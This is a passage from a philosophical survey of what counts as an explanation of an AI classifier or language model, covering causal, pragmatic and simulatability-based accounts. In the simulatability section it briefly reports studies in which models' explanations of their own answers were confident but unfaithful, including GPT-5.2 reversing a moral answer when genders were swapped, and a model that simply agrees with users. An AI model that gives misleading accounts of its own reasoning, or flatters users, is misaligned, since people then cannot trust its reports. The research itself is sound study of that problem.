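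*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues against minimality because longer explanations are often better, and against novelty because people often cite events their listeners already know about. The second objection is less serious now that novelty is optional.

### Explaining an image classifier

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) treat each pixel as a variable and the whole network as one equation that gives the output. A context is then an image, and *K* is a set of images.

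They describe a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". Any of three pairs of features may be enough for the label: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. If *K* contains the photograph and every partly covered version of it, each pair is a separate explanation. Mothilal and colleagues had used a stricter version of the definition, which would accept only the three pairs together. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) also defines an explanation relative to *K*.

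Chockler and Halpern prove that the cause condition follows from the others if the pixels don't affect one another, *K* includes every image, and the output isn't the same for all of them. Explanations are then the minimal sufficient sets of features discussed earlier. If *K* instead contains only what a nurse considers possible, the explanations of the toy classifier's flag on a photograph with ink, an irregular border and uneven colour depend on what the nurse knows:

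| What the nurse already knows about the photograph | Nontrivial explanations of the flag |
|---|---|
| None of the three features | Ink; or an irregular border and uneven colour together |
| The border is irregular | Ink; or uneven colour |
| All three features are present | None |

Uneven colour isn't enough for a flag by itself, but it is enough for someone who already knows about the border.

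In practice, *K* often represents something other than knowledge. The covered versions of the cat photograph, for example, are test cases that someone chose for the program. They don't represent uncertainty about the photograph, because the program has the whole image. Choosing the test cases is part of choosing the question, like choosing the range of permitted inputs for a guarantee.

This choice matters most when the outcome to explain is very common. Suppose a network examines brain scans and reports "no tumour". Hardly anyone in the general population has a brain tumour, so given the value of almost any single pixel, the output is very likely to be "no tumour". That pixel can count as a very good partial explanation if changing it along with some others would produce "tumour", even though it doesn't show why there is no tumour. Chockler and Halpern suggest using scans of patients whom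 doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. If we know the size of the smallest tumour, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would also be enough.

The definition can handle pixels that affect one another. For example, switching one pixel on may switch another off, just as Suzy's rock prevented Billy's from hitting the bottle. Chockler and Halpern found that none of the methods then in use accounted for such connections.

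### When the weights are already known

If an engineer has all of a classifier's weights, its response to every image follows mathematically. Mathematical facts hold in every possible situation, so under definitions that include what the questioner knows, everyone counts as already knowing them, and they cannot be new information to anyone. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) addresses this problem in general, though not for neural networks.

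Halpern solves this by letting *K* include impossible situations that the person hasn't yet ruled out. For example, someone might ask why 4,373 is the sum of two squares. A theorem of Fermat's states that an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Someone who knows the theorem but hasn't checked whether 4,373 is prime can consider a situation in which it isn't. Relative to that person's *K*, the explanation is that 4,373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1. The calculation 4,373 = 62² + 23² is only a partial explanation, because the person thinks 4,373 might have been a sum of two squares even if this equation had been false.

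An engineer could similarly consider it possible that the classifier ignores ink, even though the weights on disk rule this out. Unlike Hempel's *K*, this *K* doesn't have to contain everything that follows from what the engineer knows. The drawback is that nothing determines what would have been true if 4,373 had not been prime, so Halpern uses two models that give different answers. We don't have this problem when we ask what the classifier would do if a certain neuron's activation were 0, because we can set it to 0 and run the network.

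### Whether ignorance makes these explanations

Coffa objected that a person's ignorance can't be part of what makes something an explanation. In Halpern and Pearl's theory, ignorance doesn't affect what causes what. If Suzy's rock hit the bottle first, her throw shattered it, whatever anyone believes.

If someone knows exactly what happened, *K* contains only the actual context, and Suzy's throw meets every condition except novelty. On the original definition this person has no explanation, which Halpern and Pearl accept because the person already knows why the outcome occurred. On the current definition the person has a trivial explanation. This is much less troubling than Hempel's view, on which an all-knowing being would have no statistical explanation at all. Novelty depends on what a person already knows, and an all-knowing being can still say what shattered the bottle.

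The cause condition is more vulnerable to Coffa's complaint. Suppose Suzy's rock hit first, but the person asking thinks Billy's might have, as in the first row of the bottle table. The explanation is then that both threw, even though Billy's throw contributed nothing. If the person knew everything, only Suzy's throw would meet the condition. So the person's state of knowledge can let in an event that wasn't a cause, as well as select among those that were. We could prevent this by also requiring every part of an explanation to be part of a cause in the actual context. People who didn't know whose rock hit first would then sometimes be wrong about whether they had an explanation, but people can make the same ordinary sort of mistake about D-N explanations.

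Gärdenfors's theory has no independent causal facts for beliefs to select among. The probabilities are the person's own, and *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs* (Gärdenfors 1990) also analyses causation using contractions of belief. If a nurse wrongly thinks that hospital logos raise the classifier's scores, a logo the nurse hasn't noticed yet can explain a flag for that nurse. An all-knowing being has no explanations, because it already gives every truth a probability of 1. Coffa's complaint therefore applies in full. The theory describes what would make a flag less surprising to someone, which can be worth knowing, but something can do that without helping to produce the flag.

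Van Fraassen's theory falls between the other two. Once we fix the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation, *K* has no effect on whether "because there is ink" is a true answer. If relevance means that an intervention on the ink would change the score, then whether the ink is relevant is a fact about the network. But van Fraassen doesn't require relevance to mean this, and he uses *K* to decide whether a question arises and how good an answer is. By contrast, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* notes that on Woodward's account context only fixes the contrast class, and that once this is fixed, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is asking.

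Van Fraassen also considers an all-knowing being, and denies that its complete information would amount to a complete explanation. If it had no interests, it would never ask why anything happened, so it would have no explanations in our sense. It could get an explanation without forgetting anything, just by wanting to know why the classifier flagged this photograph and not the one beside it.

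## Whether an explanation must be one that its audience can follow

In van Fraassen's theory, an explanation depends on the question someone asks, but the questioner may be unable to follow a true answer. Many researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, hold that explaining succeeds only if someone comes to understand.

### Starting from understanding

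Hempel and Salmon treated understanding as a psychological by-product of having a correct explanation. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues instead that researchers can't say what an explanation of a network should achieve until they know what it means to understand the network. People can understand something through a representation that is partly false. For example, a subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers find their way with it more easily than with a geographically accurate map, as long as the subway map shows the right lines, stations and interchanges.

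For a network, the counterpart of the map is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that approximates the network's outputs over some range of inputs. Páez wants this model to be as faithful as possible and comprehensible to its users, with an open account of where it fails. This is sensible advice, though Páez also thinks that true explanations of a network's decisions are out of reach. Developers who have the weights already have truths about the network, but they lack ones that are short enough to follow.

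Páez doesn't want to call such maps explanations, because the word would lose its meaning if it covered whatever helps someone understand. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define it almost that broadly. They treat explaining as an act of communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. Someone may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh, for example, but not well enough to repair it. On their account, a system is explainable to an audience, for a purpose, to the extent that an explainer can give the audience information that enables them to draw the inferences they need. It makes no sense to ask how explainable a system is without naming the audience and the purpose.

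Their example of a traffic system shows that a simple rule may not be enough. The system predicts congestion at a junction from camera images, and its rule is that activity in certain pixels makes congestion more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic engineer. If they show the turn-off onto a road leading to the junction, the engineer can work out what will happen when roadworks divert the traffic. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, the engineer knows what the system responds to but not why it helps.

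Nyrup and Robinson also consider an objection adapted from Kitcher and Salmon, in which an AI system predicts that a patient won't recover from a coma and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose of an explanation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, the position of the stars would be a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that anyone who would accept an untrue one faces an ethical objection. Truth is then one of the purposes people usually have in seeking an explanation, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim made it a condition of explanation.

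Some later definitions make accuracy a condition again. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, uses a language the audience understands, and fulfils its purpose. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) define an explanation as information that helps a typical member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal, and they propose adding correctness to this definition. By contrast, in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) describe explaining as an interaction, whose quality depends on the participants' goals and tools as well as on faithfulness.

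### A text that nobody could write out

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, separates what explains an event from what people tell each other about it. Every event has an "ideal explanatory text", which contains all the causes and chances that led to the event, the laws involved, the derivations of those laws and the mechanisms at every level of detail. If time had no beginning, the text would be infinitely long. Nobody has to write it out, but scientists aim to be able to fill in any part of it, and different disciplines work on different parts.

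A remark is explanatory to the extent that it correctly reduces someone's uncertainty about what this text contains. For example, "The Geiger counter is clicking because there is uranium in that rock" gives one important part of the text. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" gives less, but it rules out a collision with another particle as the cause.

The ideal text for the lesion classifier's score of 0.93 would contain the full replay of the network, the training that set the weights, the physics of the computer, and any larger mechanism, such as a group of neurons that responds to ink. An engineer, a dermatologist and a patient would each need a different part of this text. Their needs determine which part is useful to them, but not whether it is correct.

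The ideal text also lets Railton accept some statistical explanations of events that don't happen by chance. In classical physics, the laws and the initial positions and velocities of a gas's molecules determine everything the gas does. Physicists nevertheless explain why it settles into equilibrium by calculating that almost all initial conditions lead there. The calculation doesn't trace the molecules, but it shows that the result hardly depends on exactly how they started. Similarly, suppose an engineer varies everything except the ink in an inked photograph, and the classifier still flags 99% of the versions. This percentage is informative about the original flag because it shows that the flag hardly depended on the rest of the picture.

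Railton admits he has no satisfactory measure of explanatory information. Under his definition, "the ideal text has more than a hundred words" counts as a very slight explanation of an event. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, make the more serious objection that the ideal text serves no purpose. We can't consult it, so to judge whether a remark matches it, we have to rely on currently accepted science, which van Fraassen's account already includes. They conclude that both accounts describe scientists' practice equally well, and that people choose between them according to how much objectivity they already believe in.

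Lloyd and Anderson are right about how people judge explanations. But when a technician erases the ink and the score doesn't change, the hospital concludes that its explanation was wrong all along. They can say that the hospital has changed what it accepts, but that leaves out what the hospital had been wrong about, which Railton's text is meant to supply.

### An unreadable truth and a readable falsehood

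Suppose researchers discover how a classifier works. Its score depends on 40,000 combinations of activations, none of which matches anything people have a word for, and no shorter account is accurate. The manufacturer falsely tells doctors that the classifier "looks for irregular borders", an explanation they find clear and reassuring.

| View | The mechanism nobody can follow | The story about borders |
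|---|---|---|
| Nyrup and Robinson | A poor explanation for people, unless parts of it help them draw the inferences they need | Good only if nobody needs to draw correct inferences about the classifier |
| Merry and colleagues | Doesn't make the classifier explainable to people | Fails, because it is inaccurate |
| Railton | Part of the ideal text | Gives no correct information about how the score arose |

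The pragmatic view oddly implies that the mechanism would become a good explanation if better training or software enabled people to follow it, even though nothing about the classifier had changed. Nyrup and Robinson compare explanations with sizes. For example, a height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player. The comparison is apt, but it also helps their opponents, because the height in centimetres is the same whoever we compare the person with. Railton could say that the mechanism likewise stays the same whoever the audience is.

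Railton's account still refers to a reader. It measures explanatory information by what a reader could learn if they understood every concept in the ideal text but didn't yet know its contents. If the text includes the 40,000 combinations, no actual person is such a reader. The definition still doesn't depend on what any real person knows, because it stipulates what the imaginary reader knows and doesn't know.

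In practice, some explanations are faithful but no one can use them, and others are friendly stories with little connection to what the model did. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns against both. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, think any explanation people can follow has to leave something out, since a model's complete specification might explain it fully but would be incomprehensible. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, add that a readable summary often brings in the explainer's own concepts, which readers then mistake for the model's. Doctors can't detect this from how clear the summary seems, so they need some other test.

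### Testing an explanation by prediction

One test of an explanation is whether it helps its recipient predict what the network will do. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the recipient sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the recipient also sees the output, and predicts the output for a changed input.

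Pafla and colleagues describe a clinic whose scoring rule makes the second task easy. A patient with chest pain gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and 0.5 for being over 65, and loses 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with 2 points or more see a cardiologist the same day. A nurse can tell that a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and that a raised troponin result would bring the total to 2.5. When a doctor asks the clinic's chatbot what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

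Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of the explanations that language models give for their own answers. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign, and had each model explain its answer. They then paired each question with a similar one that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. There were 7,000 pairs from seven datasets. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

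```
(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 6/20, or 30%. The explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores from 11% to 36.5%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

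Some of the explanations were readable but false. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 answered that the car should swerve.

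Passing such a test doesn't show that an explanation is true, because the result depends on which changes the researchers try. "It agrees with users" correctly predicted the answers of the model that answered yes to almost everything, but failed when someone asked "Am I wrong?" But predictions about very distant cases can depend on facts the explanation doesn't include. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, we also need to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore kept to real cases close to the original.

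### Why the score depends on the recipient

Suppose the explanation "the classifier responds to ink" is true. A nurse who didn't know this predicts the classifier's output correctly for 70 of 100 altered photographs without the explanation and 90 with it. That is an improvement of 20 out of a possible 30, so the explanation scores about 67% for the nurse. An engineer who already knew about the ink gets 90 right both times, so the same explanation scores 0 for the engineer. Dividing by the possible improvement doesn't remove this difference, because the engineer still had room to improve but learned nothing new from the explanation.

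What recipients already know can also hide the effect of an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how other programs would classify texts. The programs had misclassified half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct class would score only 50%. Yet models given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the programs' mistakes.

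Adding explanations made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the program's concept of a dentist with words like "professor" and "faculty", while another used words like "dentistry" and "teeth". Predictors averaged 71.2% with either description. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors relied mostly on their own classification of the texts. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

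Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" did not solve the problem. An "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for then beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the program worked.

An explanation can help some recipients and harm others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour, then had five other models of varying strength use the explanations to make predictions. The explanations improved the weak models' predictions but worsened those of the strong models. They were confident and specific but often wrong, so whether they look useful on average depends on which predictors the researchers pick.

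A simulatability score therefore depends on both the explanation and its recipient. It gives useful evidence about whether the explanation is true of the network, especially if the recipient starts out knowing little. But the score can be lower for a recipient who has already heard the explanation, even though the explanation is just as true.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

An explanation's audience may also lack the concepts needed to follow it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied whether people can learn such concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human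 games, and if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions to choose the full program's moves.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. Although nobody had described the concepts to them in words, all four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

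This evidence is encouraging but limited. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen by chance one time in 16. Without a comparison group, we also can't know how much of the improvement came from practice. The grandmasters may have learned a different rule that happens to recommend the same moves. Most importantly, the researchers had already discarded any concept that another program couldn't learn from examples, so we can't infer from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would be unable to learn.

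John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will need new words for what models have learned. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In their demonstrations, new words controlled the length and variety of a model's answers. People already had these concepts and taught them to the model. To explain a model, people must instead learn its concepts, and a name for one is of little use until they also learn when it applies.

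In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe in ordinary language what the new words meant, then tested whether putting those descriptions in prompts had the same effect as using the words. Some of the descriptions contained what the paper calls "machine-only synonyms", which produced the right behaviour although people could see no connection with the concept.

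### Concepts that nobody could learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks contain few alien concepts, meaning concepts that humans couldn't grasp. They call this view explanatory optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the conjecture is true. It is somewhat plausible, because networks learn about a world that people also live in, and often from text that people wrote. People have also used notation, instruments and teaching to grasp concepts far from everyday experience, such as those of quantum mechanics.

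A concept would be good evidence against the conjecture if it met three conditions: interventions show that the network uses it, other programs learn it from examples and predict the network better as a result, and people keep failing to learn it after long training with new words and diagrams, even though they have learned other concepts by the same methods. A concept that people simply haven't grasped yet is not evidence against the conjecture. Because the conjecture allows for a few exceptions, researchers would need to find many concepts that meet all three conditions, or some that account for much of what a network does. Even then, a supporter of the conjecture could argue that the teaching was at fault.

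The conjecture also depends on what counts as grasping a concept. Mathematicians can check every line of a long proof without being able to hold the whole proof in mind. If working with a concept piece by piece, with a computer's help, counts as grasping it, very little in a network would be alien. The conjecture is much more doubtful if grasping a concept means seeing at a glance how it applies. People would also be unable to follow some mechanisms that contain no alien concepts. A rule with a thousand conditions may use only familiar words, but Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, point out that no human can reason with it.

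### When the recipient is another program

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which may be a person, a group or another AI system. They consider users who have a fixed vocabulary and a limited ability to compute. A model is interpretable to such a user under three conditions:

- The model and the user apply the words in the vocabulary in the same way.
- The concepts that those words express settle the model's output. If the model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the answer.
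- The model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can reason about.

None of these conditions requires the user to be human. A program with enough memory could reason with a thousand conditions, and perhaps with the 40,000 combinations of activations. ARC also intends its estimators to use explanations that people may be unable to understand.

"Understandable" can keep a definite meaning here if it refers to what the recipient can do, as it does for Nyrup and Robinson. But the definition has to limit the recipient's computing power, because a program that can run a copy of the classifier will predict every output without an explanation, which would make every network understandable to it. A fair test would give the program too little time to run the copy, and compare its predictions on new cases with and without the explanation. The test would also have to rule out the shortcut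 that Poché and colleagues found, in which a predictor does well because it can do the original task.

Suppose a second program understands the lesion classifier by this test, and the doctors do not. The second program can warn them about flags that are probably due to ink, but they still need evidence about that program, such as its track record or a proof they can check, before they can rely on its warnings.

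Merry and colleagues' framework offers a partial solution, because it separates a claim about part of a model from the evidence for the claim. Their example is the claim that one part of a model creates a U-shaped curve, with the lowest risk at age 50. A patient can understand this without following the derivation that proves it. Similarly, a program could check evidence too long for any person to follow, and doctors could receive a one-sentence claim. This works only if some short claim in human terms is accurate. For the classifier with 40,000 combinations, no such claim exists, so the classifier could be explainable to the program but not to the doctors.
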